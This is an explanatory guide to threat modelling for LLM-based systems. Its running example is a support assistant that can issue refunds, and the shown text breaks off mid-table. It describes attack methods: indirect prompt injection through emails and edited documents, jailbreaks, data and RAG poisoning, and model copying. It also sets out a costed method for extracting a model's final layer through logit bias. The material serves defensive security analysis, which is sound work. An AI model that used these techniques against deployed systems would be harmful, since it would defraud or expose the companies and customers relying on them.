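# Threat modelling for LLM systems from training to operation, and rating threats by severity

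## What a threat model of an LLM system contains

Threat modelling means studying a system on paper to find out how someone could attack it, and deciding how to respond. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a short statement by practitioners, defines it as analysing representations of a system to highlight security and privacy concerns. A representation can be a whiteboard sketch, so the work can start before any code exists. The written result, called a threat model, describes what the team wants to protect, who might attack it, what those attackers know and can reach, and what could go wrong.

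Software companies have worked this way since about 1999. Products built on a large language model (LLM) need the same treatment, with some additions. An LLM is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. For example, a company might use an LLM assistant for customer support. The assistant reads customers' emails, searches the company's documents for answers, writes replies and can issue refunds.

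### The model and the system around it

The model in that assistant only takes in text and puts out text. Other software fetches the emails, searches the documents and calls the payment service, and an attacker may find any of it easier to break than the model. For this reason, *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of threats to deployed products, defines an LLM system as all the components that put a model to use: interfaces, databases, input and output processing, and the model itself. Its example is ChatGPT, where a problem in an open-source dependency, rather than in the model, leaked users' names, email addresses and payment details.

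Four terms describe how a general model becomes a particular product. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns of language from vast amounts of unlabelled text, much of it from the internet. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of data for one task, such as the company's old support tickets. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds relevant passages in a document store and adds them to the model's input alongside the question, so the company can change an answer by editing a document, without retraining the model. An agent is software that takes its own actions towards a goal someone has set. In an LLM agent, the surrounding program carries out the step specified in the model's output, feeds the result back as new input, and repeats.

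Each of these also adds people who can influence what the system does. Pre-training adds anyone who publishes on the web, fine-tuning adds anyone who wrote a support ticket, RAG adds anyone who can edit a document in the store, and an agent adds anyone who controls the text its tools return.

### Threat, vulnerability and the rest of the vocabulary

Security specialists do not use their own words uniformly. A threat, according to Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling*, is an action that can cause harm, but some communities use the same word for the person who carries it out. Applied to one worry about the support assistant, a refund that nobody owes, the main terms divide up like this:

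| Term | Meaning | In the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Something that could go wrong and do harm | An email could contain instructions that lead the assistant to pay a false refund |
| Vulnerability | A weakness that makes the threat possible | The refund function pays whatever the model's output requests, with no check against the order |
| Attack | A deliberate attempt to use the weakness | A fraudster writes such an email and sends it |
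| Likelihood | How probable it is that someone tries and succeeds | Fairly high: anyone can write to the support address, and success pays cash |
| Impact | The harm done if the attack succeeds | The company loses the money, up to any limit on the refund function |
| Severity | A number or label that combines impact with likelihood, or with ease of attack, to rank threats | The team rates the false refund "high" and a delayed reply "low" |
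| Risk | The exposure that likelihood and impact together create for this company | The refund fraud that the company must expect until it adds a check |

Sources differ most in how they use the last two terms. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on AI, describes risk as a measure of how far an event threatens something and of the severity of the outcome. "Severity" there means roughly what the table calls impact. Moia and colleagues derive severity from both likelihood and impact, and CVSS, the most common scoring system for software flaws, uses ease of exploitation where others use likelihood. A "severe" rating can therefore measure different things in different documents.

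Harms traditionally fall into three categories. Confidentiality fails when someone learns what they had no right to know, as when the assistant pastes one customer's address into a reply to another. Integrity fails when someone alters data or behaviour without authorisation, as in the false refund. Availability fails when legitimate users cannot get the service, for example when a flood of enormous emails uses up the assistant's computing budget and customers have to wait.

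Moia and colleagues file each threat under one heading, the property it mainly damages. Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal for generative AI, misuse, which means getting around the owner's limits on a system's output. Moia and colleagues class this as an integrity failure, since the model no longer behaves as its developers intended. This disagreement matters little, but choosing one heading per threat can do more damage, because an analyst who records only the main harm may score the others as zero. A planted instruction, for example, may leak data, trigger a payment or stop the service, so the NIST taxonomy lists that kind of attack under all three headings.

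### The attacks that recur

In their NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues state that an LLM receives data and instructions through the same channel. This design makes many attacks on LLM systems in operation possible. The developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the customer's email and the retrieved documents reach the model as one continuous text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which parts the model should follow as instructions. Prompt injection exploits this. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which text from a web form runs as a database command.

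An attacker can inject a prompt directly, by typing hostile instructions to the model, or indirectly, by planting them in content that the model later reads, such as a web page, a document or an email. Adam Shostack, a threat-modelling consultant, keeps a harmless example of indirect injection on his company's website, in a comment that asks any LLM summarising the page to praise his training courses. He describes it in *PHANTOM-B*, a guide to threats for companies that build on LLMs (Shostack, 2026).

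The support assistant is hard to classify under this distinction because the customer who writes the email is both the person it serves and an outside source of text. The NIST definition depends on whether the attacker is the system's primary user. Moia and colleagues count instructions hidden in an email as indirect injection, which fits here because the assistant works for the company and the email is material it processes. The same words typed into a chat window on the company's website would be a direct injection.

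Shostack calls prompt injection "currently unsolvable" on the grounds that the model compresses system prompts and user text into the same statistical tokens. That is a judgement about present models, not a proof, but a defender would be unwise to assume it is wrong. He imagines an LLM that approves expense claims with no other control in place. A claimant adds a story about how approving such expenses keeps employees loyal, and the LLM approves a luxury hotel bill. In his account, the damage is limited only by what the LLM can do, so for the support assistant, the refund function matters more than the wording of the email.

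A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse, such as a customer's message that talks the assistant into writing abuse. Moia and colleagues observe that writers often use the term interchangeably with "prompt injection". A single message can be both, but a prompt injection doesn't always have to overcome a refusal. For example, an email can trigger a false refund without doing so, because issuing refunds is part of the assistant's job.

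Poisoning means tampering with data or weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker might plant text where the next pre-training run will collect it, or publish a doctored model for others to download. The NIST glossary limits the term to the training stage, while Moia and colleagues also apply it to the document store of a RAG system, where no training happens. A false refund policy slipped into the support assistant's documents is poisoning in this wider sense. If the planted text also contains instructions to the model, it is an indirect prompt injection too, but the team should count it as a single threat.

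Two further attacks take something out of the system. In data extraction, the attacker gets the model to reveal text it should not disclose. Models memorise parts of their training data, so an assistant fine-tuned on old tickets might repeat a customer's address from one of them. Similar questions can also reveal the system prompt or a confidential document that the search component has just retrieved.

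In model copying, an attacker either sends the model many queries and trains an imitation on the answers or, if the model runs on a device the attacker holds, takes the file and analyses it. Vassilev and colleagues point out that copying is often a step towards further attacks, because an attacker who has the architecture and weights can prepare stronger ones than an attacker who only sees replies.

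### The four questions

The most common starting point for threat modelling in industry is four questions. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) traces them to work between 2006 and 2014. Shostack chose the wording with some care and dislikes paraphrase.

The first question is "What are we working on?" Teams often answer with a data flow diagram, which shows where information enters, moves and leaves, but any picture that gets people to agree will do. Shostack avoids asking what the team is *building*, because that word can lead the team to analyse everything at once, including finished parts that are hard to change. For the support assistant, the team has to state whether the product is in development or in operation, who uses it, where the model runs, and which functions it can call.

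The next question is "What can go wrong?" The plain wording keeps a meeting from stalling on what counts as a threat and lets people without security training contribute. Answering it properly requires describing the attacker, because someone who sees only the assistant's replies (a black-box attacker) can do less than someone who holds the weights (a white-box attacker). Checklists also help. STRIDE, the best known, covers the whole system, and Shostack intends PHANTOM-B to supplement it for the parts that contain an LLM.

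Then the team asks "What are we going to do about it?" It can mitigate a threat, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. The company could require a person to approve refunds above a certain sum, remove the refund function, accept small losses, or insure against large ones. A team can hardly choose among these responses without knowing how bad each threat is, which none of the four questions covers. Moia and colleagues start their own ratings from the observation that no company or government has the resources to remove every threat. Rating by severity therefore belongs between the second question and the third. Another reason not to leave it late is Shostack's warning that risks discovered late tend to cause arguments about priority.

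The fourth question, "Did we do a good job?", was at first a mechanical check that the team had a diagram and had found some threats. It later also covered whether anyone had filed the problems and fixed them. The Threat Modeling Manifesto asks instead whether the job was good *enough*, which suits teams that are just starting. Where threats have severity ratings, the question also covers whether a second analyst would give the same scores and whether the scores still hold after the product has changed.

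The analyst describes the system, states what the attacker knows and can do, and lists the threats in development and in operation. The analyst then rates the threats, adjusts the ratings to fit the system, and finally checks the result and keeps it up to date.

### Why a list of attacks is not a threat model

Catalogues of attacks on LLMs are easy to find, but a threat model has to identify which of those attacks apply to the system. Moia and colleagues reviewed 198 publications and compiled a catalogue of 52 threats. They warn that "Not every threat applies to every possible scenario", where a scenario is one LLM system at one stage of its life, with its use and design choices fixed.

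If a phone app contains the model, anyone with the phone can extract the file, study it and query it without limit. Copying the model from the device then belongs near the top of the list of threats, at least if the model is worth stealing. The support assistant's model runs on a server, so customers have no file to take and this threat can be left off the list. Copying the model through queries stays on the list, because customers can still query a hosted model. A company that rents a general model from a provider loses little if someone imitates it, but a company that fine-tuned one on its own data may lose a good deal.

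The threat of code execution depends on a different design choice, whether the application runs code that the model writes. Moia and colleagues describe an application that solves mathematical problems by having the model write a program, which the application then runs. An attacker who can steer the model's output can therefore run code on the application's server. In a plain chatbot, the same output is only displayed as text. The support assistant as described runs no code, so its team can set the threat aside, but must add it back as soon as someone adds a feature that analyses customers' spreadsheets by running generated scripts. The team should also check that no later component runs the assistant's output as code. Vassilev and colleagues note that systems use model output to fill in parts of web pages as well as to build commands, so text that looks inert to the developer may still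 trigger an action later.

A catalogue also leaves out whose threats it lists. Shostack insists that every threat model is written from somebody's perspective. The company behind the support assistant cannot change its provider's pre-training data, so for the company, the threat of poisoned data is mainly a reason to choose one model over another. For the provider, the same threat concerns its own data collection.

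An entry in a threat model describes how a threat applies to a particular product, whereas a catalogue entry such as "indirect prompt injection" is the same for every product. The support assistant's entry would record that anyone with an email address can put text in front of the model once the product is in operation, and that the refund function acts on the model's output without checking the order, so money is paid to a fraudster. It would also include a severity rating with the reasons for it, and the name of whoever has to decide between an approval step and a refund limit.

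## Describe the system: lifecycle stage, use and design choices

To determine which attacks apply to its product, a team has to describe the product precisely enough that two people would rule out the same threats. Moia and colleagues describe each scenario with a short code that gives the product's lifecycle stage, its use and seven design choices.

### The lifecycle

The code is based on a two-axis model of the lifecycle. One axis separates development, before release, from operation, after release. The other separates work on the ordinary software (DevOps) from work on the language model (LLMOps).

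A project starts with planning, when the team sets requirements, sketches the architecture and picks a model. The team also decides whether to use an existing model unchanged or to train or fine-tune one on its own data, which determines how much model work follows. In system development, programmers write, build and test the surrounding software.

Work on the model begins with data engineering, where the team collects and prepares text for training or for a RAG document store. In model development, the team trains or fine-tunes the model, or builds the database and chooses a retrieval method for RAG, and then evaluates the result. Integration joins the tested model to the software and ends in release. In operation, the software and the model run together and the team monitors both. A company that sells general-purpose models may skip integration, because the model is the product.

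For simplicity, Moia and colleagues' diagram omits a loop in which feedback and new data gathered during operation can go through small rounds of collection, training and integration. If a product learns from its users, its development continues after release, and its training data remains exposed to threats.

### The scenario string

The code is a string of nine fields, in the order ST/UC/DP/DI/SL/SI/IO/AR/CL:

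| Field | What it describes | Values |
|---|---|---|
| ST, stage | Before or after release | D development, O operation |
| UC, use case | What the team is making, or how people use it | In development: FM creating a foundation model, FT fine-tuning, RG preparing a RAG store. In operation: CB chatbot, AP LLM-integrated application, AG agent |
| DP, data provenance | Where the training data comes from | U public, R private, H both |
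| DI, infrastructure | Where the team builds or runs the system | P own premises, C cloud, D user's device, H a mixture |
| SL, software libraries | Who wrote the components | P the company, O open-source projects, H both |
| SI, shared infrastructure | Whether different users share the same model | Y yes, N no |
| IO, prompt input origin | How prompts reach the model | T text field, A application, V voice, H several ways |
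| AR, access to resources | What the system can reach | N nothing, T tools, D databases, S device sensors, I internet, H several |
| CL, continuous learning | Whether the model learns from use | N no, U from user feedback, F by federated learning, where many parties contribute to training without handing over their data |

A letter's meaning depends on its field, so D can stand for development, device or database. Development scenarios leave the last three fields empty.

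The three uses of a model in operation differ in who controls the model's input and what happens to its output. A chatbot's user types whatever they like and reads the answer. In an LLM-integrated application, other software turns the user's input into a prompt and processes the answer before showing it. In an agent, the output determines what the system does next.

Some combinations of lifecycle stage, use and design choices are invalid by definition. A model cannot be created or fine-tuned on a user's device, only agents can read sensors, and a chatbot can access databases but not the internet. An analyst must therefore classify a system that searches the web as an application or an agent, even if its maker calls it a chatbot.

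### Two scenarios decoded

Two of the four worked examples are a chatbot that runs entirely on the user's phone or computer, and the application that solves mathematical problems by running code from the model. Moia and colleagues code them like this:

| Field | On-device chatbot | Mathematics application |
|---|---|---|
| ST, stage | O | O |
| UC, use case | CB | AP |
| DP, data provenance | U | H |
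| DI, infrastructure | D | H |
| SL, software libraries | O | H |
| SI, shared infrastructure | N | Y |
| IO, prompt input origin | T | A |
| AR, access to resources | N | H |
| CL, continuous learning | N | U |

The chatbot is in operation. Its model was trained on public data, and all its software is open source. Each user has a separate copy and types into a text field. The model can't access anything else and doesn't learn from use.

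DI:D changes the threat list most. Besides exposing the model file, it adds malware as a threat, because the provider can't control what else runs on the device. It also makes it easier to mount side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from by-products of computation such as timing or power consumption. But conversations never leave the device, so attackers can't intercept them in transit and a hosting company's employees can't read them. To pose as the user, an attacker needs the device itself or malware on it, and Moia and colleagues rate impersonation as a lower threat here than in the cloud.

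Most of the remaining letters remove threats from the list. SI:N removes leaks between users who share a model, and CL:N removes poisoned feedback. AR:N removes hostile web pages that the system fetches itself, but a user can still paste in website text that contains hidden instructions. IO:T keeps jailbreaks on the list because the user can try any wording. With SL:O, the team still has to consider compromised or outdated components.

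The mathematics application differs from the chatbot in every field except the stage. DI:H means its interface runs on the user's device and the model on a cloud provider's servers. An attacker can still take the interface apart, but would find access keys there rather than the model's weights. Hosting the model in the cloud adds the threats of intercepted traffic, fake servers and insiders at both the developer and the provider. SI:Y adds the risk that poor isolation exposes one user's data to another. AR:H covers tools and the internet here, so the team has to add code execution and instructions planted in web pages to its list of threats. CL:U adds the risk that dishonest ratings distort later training. IO:A gives users less control over the prompt than a text field would, but the application may still append their words to its template.

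DP:H means that the developer fine-tuned a publicly trained model on private data. Someone could steal or alter that data where it is stored, and the model may repeat it. Moia and colleagues mark data provenance "Not applicable" for every operation use in their table of valid choices, but all three of their operation examples fill the field in. The examples are the better guide, because a model can still reveal private training data long after training ends. The paper's list of defences also supports filling it in, because it links checks on the model's output, which happen in operation, to the choice of data.

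A more practical problem with the letter H is that AR:H could describe both the mathematics application and an agent that reads a customer database and a phone's location, even though the two face different threats. Writing out the resources, as in AR:T+I, avoids the ambiguity.

### The support assistant in full

The company behind the support assistant starts from an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. It fine-tunes this model on past support tickets and builds a RAG store from its refund policy, product manuals and internal help pages. The finished system runs on servers in a shared cloud.

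When an email arrives, an orchestrating program puts it into a template with the system prompt and sends the result to the model. The model's output can request a document search, a reply or a refund, which is issued without a check. The program repeats this agent loop until a reply goes out. Customers can mark each reply as helpful or unhelpful, and every month the company fine-tunes the model again on the replies marked helpful.

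UC takes only one value, so the product needs three strings:

| Scenario | String |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on tickets | `ST:D/UC:FT/DP:H/DI:C/SL:H/SI:N/IO/AR/CL` |
| Preparing the document store | `ST:D/UC:RG/DP:R/DI:C/SL:H/SI:N/IO/AR/CL` |
| In operation | `ST:O/UC:AG/DP:H/DI:C/SL:H/SI:Y/IO:A/AR:T+D+I/CL:U` |

SI is N in development because no customer uses the model yet. It becomes Y in operation, when all customers share one model. The use is AG rather than AP because the model's output determines whether a customer gets a refund.

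The email belongs as an I under access to resources (AR), where Moia and colleagues list the processing of emails and web pages. The entry under IO is A, because the orchestrating program writes the prompt. An analyst could easily mistake the email for the user's prompt and code it only under IO, and may then overlook indirect prompt injection, which is among the main threats to this product.

### The data flow diagram and its trust boundaries

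A string shows what kind of system the team has but not where an email goes after it arrives, so the team also draws a data flow diagram. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a study of a healthcare assistant, uses the four standard elements: processes, data stores, external entities (people or systems outside the product) and the data flows between them. Shostack argues that such diagrams need no extension for LLMs. In his example, a company downloads model weights from Hugging Face, a public repository, and he draws the weights like any other component.

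In the support assistant's diagram, the external entities are customers, the payment service and the staff who edit documents. The processes are the orchestrating program, the model, the search component, the refund function and the monthly retraining job. The data stores hold documents, old tickets, customers' ratings and the model's weights.

The team then marks the trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass between parts that it trusts to different degrees. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, map threats onto eight boundaries in a healthcare assistant and treat every flow across one as a possible route for an attack. The support assistant has at least six flows of this kind:

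| Flow | Boundary | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Email to the orchestrating program | Public to company | Anyone can write the text |
| Passages from the document store to the program | Document editors to assistant | Anyone with editing rights can change the answers |
| Output from the model to the program | Model to program | The output may follow instructions from any text in the prompt |
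| Refund request to the payment service | Assistant to company's money | The amount comes from the model's output |
| Reply to the customer | Company to public | The reply may contain confidential text |
| Ratings to the retraining job | Public to model's weights | Strangers influence the next version |

A further boundary surrounds the whole diagram, because the cloud provider's staff may be able to reach the machines on which everything runs.

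Where a team draws trust boundaries affects which threats it finds. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* puts the orchestrator and interaction with the LLM in separate zones, and assumes that data flows within a zone are secure. Suppose the support team makes the same assumption but draws a single zone around everything in its cloud account. The model's request to the refund function then counts as secure because it stays inside the zone, even though a stranger's email may have caused it. The team should therefore trust the model's output no more than the least trustworthy text in the prompt, and draw a boundary between the model and anything that acts on its output.

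The degree of trust also depends on whom the analysis is meant to protect. *ToolMinimize* (2026) describes a way to limit how much of a user's private data an agent passes on. Its threat model marks the boundary between user and agent as trusted, because the user chose to interact, and the boundary between agent and tool as only semi-trusted, because the tool's operator has its own data policies. These labels make sense for a customer worried about privacy, but a company worried about refund fraud has to mark the boundary with its customers as untrusted.

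### What the string leaves out

The string has no field for the model's origin. Moia and colleagues mention in prose that the on-device chatbot uses an off-the-shelf model, but its string would be the same if the developer had trained one from scratch on public data. The origin matters for the support assistant because attackers can download its base model and study it.

Persistent memory, the information an agent keeps from one task to the next, has no field either, although Moia and colleagues name memory as a usual part of an agent. The team should record who can write to it. In the system model of *MemLineage* (2026), a design for protecting agent memory, entries can come from the surrounding program at a user's request, from the agent itself, or from other agents and tools with permission to write. A search step later adds some of these entries to a new prompt, so text from one conversation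 can affect another. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes attackers who use ordinary conversation to get an agent to save an instruction that later changes which tools the agent uses. Keeping user memories apart from system policies doesn't necessarily prevent this, because the agent still consults the user memories when it plans.

UC:AG can mean one agent or many. In Moia and colleagues' example of a personal assistant, agents on users' devices send data to a central agent in the cloud, but the string does not show that there is more than one agent. Each additional agent adds a boundary, and *ToolMinimize* assigns that boundary variable trust because the user consented only to the first agent's practices.

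Many agents also reach their tools through separate servers, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard interface for this. As *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) explains, a host program offers tools to the agent, the agent selects and calls them, and their results may go back into the model's input. Both the calls and the results can therefore be dangerous. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026), which analyses the code of such servers, cites a published vulnerability in a server for managing Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. Log text that the server returned could influence a later tool call. The support assistant would face a similar problem if a payment server returned order details with a note written by the customer.

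The last omission is access to resources during training and testing. Moia and colleagues mark this as not applicable in development, which is right for a model that only learns from text. But developers also train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. These attempts need an environment with tools, and so do realistic tests. If the support team tests against the live payment service, the assistant can pay out real money before release.

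An analyst can cover these gaps with five more fields:

| Added field | Values | Support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| BM, base model | O the company's own, W open weights, R rented from a provider | W |
| PM, persistent memory | N none, U separate for each user, S shared | N |
| MA, several agents | N only one, C several under the company's control, X some under outside control | N |
| TS, tool servers | N none, C the company's own, X outside servers | N |
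| TE, training and test environments | N none, S sealed off with dummy services, L connected to live services | S |

The assistant keeps nothing between email threads, and its refund function is part of the orchestrating program, which calls the payment service directly. Its operation string now ends with `BM:W/PM:N/MA:N/TS:N/TE:S`. TE appears in the operation string as well as the development strings because the company retrains and tests the model every month.

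### The stages in an official standard

A company may also have to describe its system in the terms of an official standard. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, divides the lifecycle into five phases and maps them to the stages in ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology. They correspond roughly to the phases of Moia and colleagues:

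| ETSI | ISO/IEC 22989 | Moia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Design and development | Planning |
| Development | Design and development | System development, data engineering, model development, integration |
| Deployment | Deployment | Release, at the end of integration |
| Maintenance | Operations and monitoring | Operation |
| End of life | Retirement | None |

ETSI also assigns duties by role. A developer creates or adapts a model or system, and a system operator deploys or maintains one. The support company fine-tunes the model and runs the product, so it has both roles and can't leave the developer's duties to whoever published the weights.

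Some of the requirements apply directly to fields in the string. Developers must have dedicated environments for development and tuning, with technical controls that keep them separate. Non-public training data may be present only in training and development environments, so the old tickets must not be on the servers that handle customer queries. Companies must also repeat their data checks whenever they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning, which for the support assistant means every month.

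ETSI is less consistent about when threat modelling takes place. Its definition limits the activity to the design and development phases, but a later provision requires companies to address the risks of any new or updated setting "at any stage of the AI lifecycle". The later provision is more useful because it covers changes made after release. For example, if the support team gives the assistant a persistent memory, PM changes from N to U or S, and the team has to look for new threats even though the product has been in operation for months.

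End of life is the clearest addition to the two-stage model. Guidance from Ireland's national cyber security centre, NCSC (2026), also treats it as a separate stage. ETSI requires a company that decommissions a model or system to securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. The support company retrains monthly, so it accumulates old weights, any of which may contain memorised customer tickets. The team can give ST a third value, R for retirement, and list the threats to those copies as a separate scenario.

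## State what the attacker knows and can do

The support team now knows where an email goes and which trust boundaries it crosses. The team also has to describe the attacker to judge how hard an attack would be. A dishonest customer and an engineer with a copy of the model might both want a false refund, but they would attack differently, so a defence that stops one may not stop the other.

### Five attributes of an attacker

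Analysts often sum up an attacker in one term, such as "black-box". That term covers only what the attacker knows, and at least four other attributes affect the threat. For a fraudster who emails the support assistant, the team might record:

| Attribute | What the team states | The email fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the model and the software around it | Suspects that an LLM writes the replies |
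| Access | What the attacker can read, send or change | Sends emails and reads the replies |
| Goal | What the attacker wants | A refund that nobody owes |
| Budget | The attacker's money, time and skill | A few evenings and some free email accounts |
| Attempts | How many tries the attacker gets | As many as the company processes before it notices |

Vassilev and colleagues cover the first three in their NIST taxonomy. They describe access as a set of capabilities, four of which apply to generative AI. An attacker with training data control can insert or change training examples. One with query access can send inputs to the model and receive its outputs. Resource control lets the attacker change documents or web pages the model reads while it runs, and model control lets the attacker change the model's parameters. For older, predictive systems, the taxonomy also lists control of source code,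 including third-party libraries. The support team should keep this capability because its own program relies on open-source components.

One attacker can have several of these capabilities. For example, someone who emails the support assistant has both query access and a form of resource control.

An attacker's budget is easy to confuse with the number of attempts they can make. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) counts both the tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) and the queries an attack uses. The number of tokens determines the bill, while the number of queries determines how long the attack takes, because providers limit how many a customer can send in a given time. An email costs the fraudster almost nothing, so the constraint is how many emails the company will accept.

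The number of attempts can matter more than the success rate of each one. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a success rate of 1%, a hundred emails give the fraudster a 63% chance of a refund, and five hundred give more than 99%. Real attempts aren't independent, since the assistant may turn down the same wording every time and the fraudster learns from each refusal. Even so, a 1% success rate in testing is hard to interpret unless the team also states how many attempts an attacker gets.

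### The three knowledge classes

A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and architecture. A grey-box attacker is anywhere in between, and might know the architecture but not the weights, or have data similar to the training data.

Vassilev and colleagues define white-box more strictly, as full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Under their definition, someone who downloads an open-weight model is a grey-box attacker if the publisher kept the training data secret. The looser definition is more useful here, because having the weights makes the biggest practical difference. An attacker who has them can calculate how a small change to the input would change the output, and can search systematically for an input that works instead of guessing.

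A team can also test against a white-box attacker without believing that one exists. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the main reason to study white-box attacks is to see how a system performs in the worst case.

Researchers developed these classes for models, but an attacker may also know about other parts of an LLM system. A stranger who has the weights may not know that the refund function exists, while a former support agent who knows nothing about the weights may know which refunds attract no attention. The former agent is probably more dangerous for refund fraud, so the team should record knowledge of the model and knowledge of the surrounding software separately.

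Real attackers do not always use the most sophisticated method available. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector that uses images of web pages to identify phishing. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that attackers had manipulated to fool it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images rather than using the optimisation techniques common in the research literature.

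### Degrees of black-box access

Attackers who know equally little about a model can have very different access to it. The most restrictive interface returns only text, so an attacker can see whether an attempt worked but learns little about how close a failed attempt came to working.

Some interfaces also return token probabilities. A model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary before producing each token, and the provider may return the highest few. An attacker can then see that a change of wording made the desired answer more likely, even though the reply stayed the same. Vassilev and colleagues make the same distinction for attacks on classifiers, where score-based attackers see the model's confidence and decision-based attackers see only the predicted class. They add that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier, so a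 generous query limit may not stop such attacks.

A fine-tuning interface gives the attacker even more power. A customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a version of the model on them. An attacker who is a customer can therefore change the weights without seeing them, so Vassilev and colleagues class both this access and open weights as model control. The attacker can use it to train away the model's refusals. If the provider keeps each customer's version separate, the danger is mainly misuse by that customer, because other customers' models don't change.

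Customers of the support assistant see only the model's text, and the orchestrating program hides the model's search and refund requests from them. They can also see whether a refund arrives. Because of the monthly retraining, the rating button gives them a slow, weak way to fine-tune the model. The team should therefore describe its customers as having more than query access.

### Why a black-box model may not stay one

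Publishing a model's weights gives everyone white-box access to it. The support assistant runs on a fine-tuned version of such a model. An attacker who knows which model was fine-tuned has grey-box access to the assistant, because they can get the weights of a closely related model.

The company could try to keep the name of the base model secret, but it shouldn't rely on that. In a report on weight theft, RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, points out that a model's architecture contains much less information than its weights, that many more people need to know it, and that an engineer can memorise it. The base model's name contains even less information, so it is even easier to remember.

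A model related to the target is useful to an attacker because attacks can transfer between models. The attacker develops an attack on a substitute model they have white-box access to, then tries it on the target. Some attackers train the substitute on the target's own answers. Others develop the attack against several models at once and do not query the target until they are ready. Vassilev and colleagues report that transfer depends on the target's own vulnerability and the substitute's complexity. One explanation for transfer is that models trained for similar tasks learn similar boundaries between answers. Researchers got past the email protection of Proofpoint, a security company, by training a shadow copy of its model and applying what they learned from it.

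Most of this evidence comes from classifiers, and an attack that works on the support assistant's base model may fail on the fine-tuned version. The team has both models, so it can test this. Transfer also weakens monitoring, because an attacker who practises on a downloaded copy may fail hundreds of times where the company cannot see, then send it only one suspicious email.

Queries can also reveal internals directly. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 on commercial models, using a weakness in the final layer. At that point the model has reduced the prompt *p* to a list of *h* numbers, the hidden state *g*(*p*). It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix **W** to get one score for each of the *l* tokens in its vocabulary:

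**z** = **W** · *g*(*p*)

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. In the LLaMA models, for example, *l* is 32,000 and *h* is between 4,096 and 8,192. However varied the prompts, the score lists can therefore vary in only *h* independent ways. An attacker who collects the score lists for *n* prompts as the columns of a matrix **Q** has

**Q** = **W** · **H**, so rank(**Q**) ≤ *h*

where **H** holds the hidden states and the rank is the number of independent columns. As the attacker adds prompts, the rank grows until it reaches *h* and then stops, which reveals the model's width. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model, it stopped at 2,048, the correct figure. A further step recovers **W** itself, up to an unknown linear transformation.

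No provider returned scores for every token, but several returned probabilities for the top few and let customers raise or lower any token's score, a setting called logit bias. Carlini and colleagues combined the two to reconstruct the missing scores. They extracted the whole final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and confirmed their widths as 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which they withheld at OpenAI's request, and estimated that extracting its final layer would cost $2,000 to $8,000, depending on the version.

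OpenAI had approved the experiments in advance. After hearing the results, OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive. As one defence, the paper proposes refusing requests that combine logit bias with a request for probabilities, since the attack is ten times cheaper with both.

The attack recovered only one layer, so it did not give the attacker white-box access to the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to the next layer and no immediate practical use for the one they had. For a threat model, it matters more that two harmless-looking settings determined how much a stranger could learn. The support assistant replies by email and returns no probabilities, so its customers can't use this method. If the company offers other businesses a programming interface to the assistant, the team will have to reassess this threat.

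### Testing the published labels

Moia and colleagues label 43 of their 52 threats black-box and nine white-box, with no grey-box class. The white-box threats are model poisoning, two ways of reconstructing private data from a model's internal values, two attacks that flip bits in the hardware's memory, and four attacks through prompts, including those that use optimisation to find a successful input.

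The other 43 threats are black-box, but an ordinary stranger could not attempt all of them. They include leaking information from a graphics processor, for which Moia and colleagues' own severity rating assumes physical access and high privileges. They also include manipulating a model with plain instructions, for which the rating assumes only network access and an ordinary account, and poisoning a document store, which requires some way to get text into the store. The labels are defensible as descriptions of what the attacker knows, but a team that reads them as measures of difficulty will misjudge the threats.

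The black-box label is harder to defend for reverse engineering, which Moia and colleagues describe as a way to get the structure and weights of a model that runs on the user's device. The attacker starts with black-box knowledge but ends with white-box knowledge, and can then attempt the optimisation attacks that were previously out of reach. For a product like the on-device chatbot, the team should record both states, because the second determines what the attacker can do next.

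Some white-box labels overstate the access an attacker needs against particular products. Moia and colleagues classify chat template injection as white-box, but an attacker could plausibly carry it out with only the template, the fixed pattern of markers that separates the system prompt, the user's text and the model's replies. Publishers of open-weight models usually release this template with the weights, so an outsider who knows the support assistant's base model could look up the template. The label for "output metadata manipulation" may also overstate the access needed if the metadata are token probabilities, which some providers return to any paying customer.

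The team can treat the published label as a first guess and write down exactly what an attacker of its own product would have to know.

### How attackers get in

Moia and colleagues also sort attacks by strategy, and their eleven strategies are a useful check on whether the team has thought only about prompts:

| Strategy | What the attacker does | Way into the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | Types hostile instructions to the model | None by email; a chat window would add one |
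| Indirect prompt | Plants instructions in material the model reads | An email or an edited document |
| Supply chain | Tampers with a component or a pre-trained model | The base model or an open-source library |
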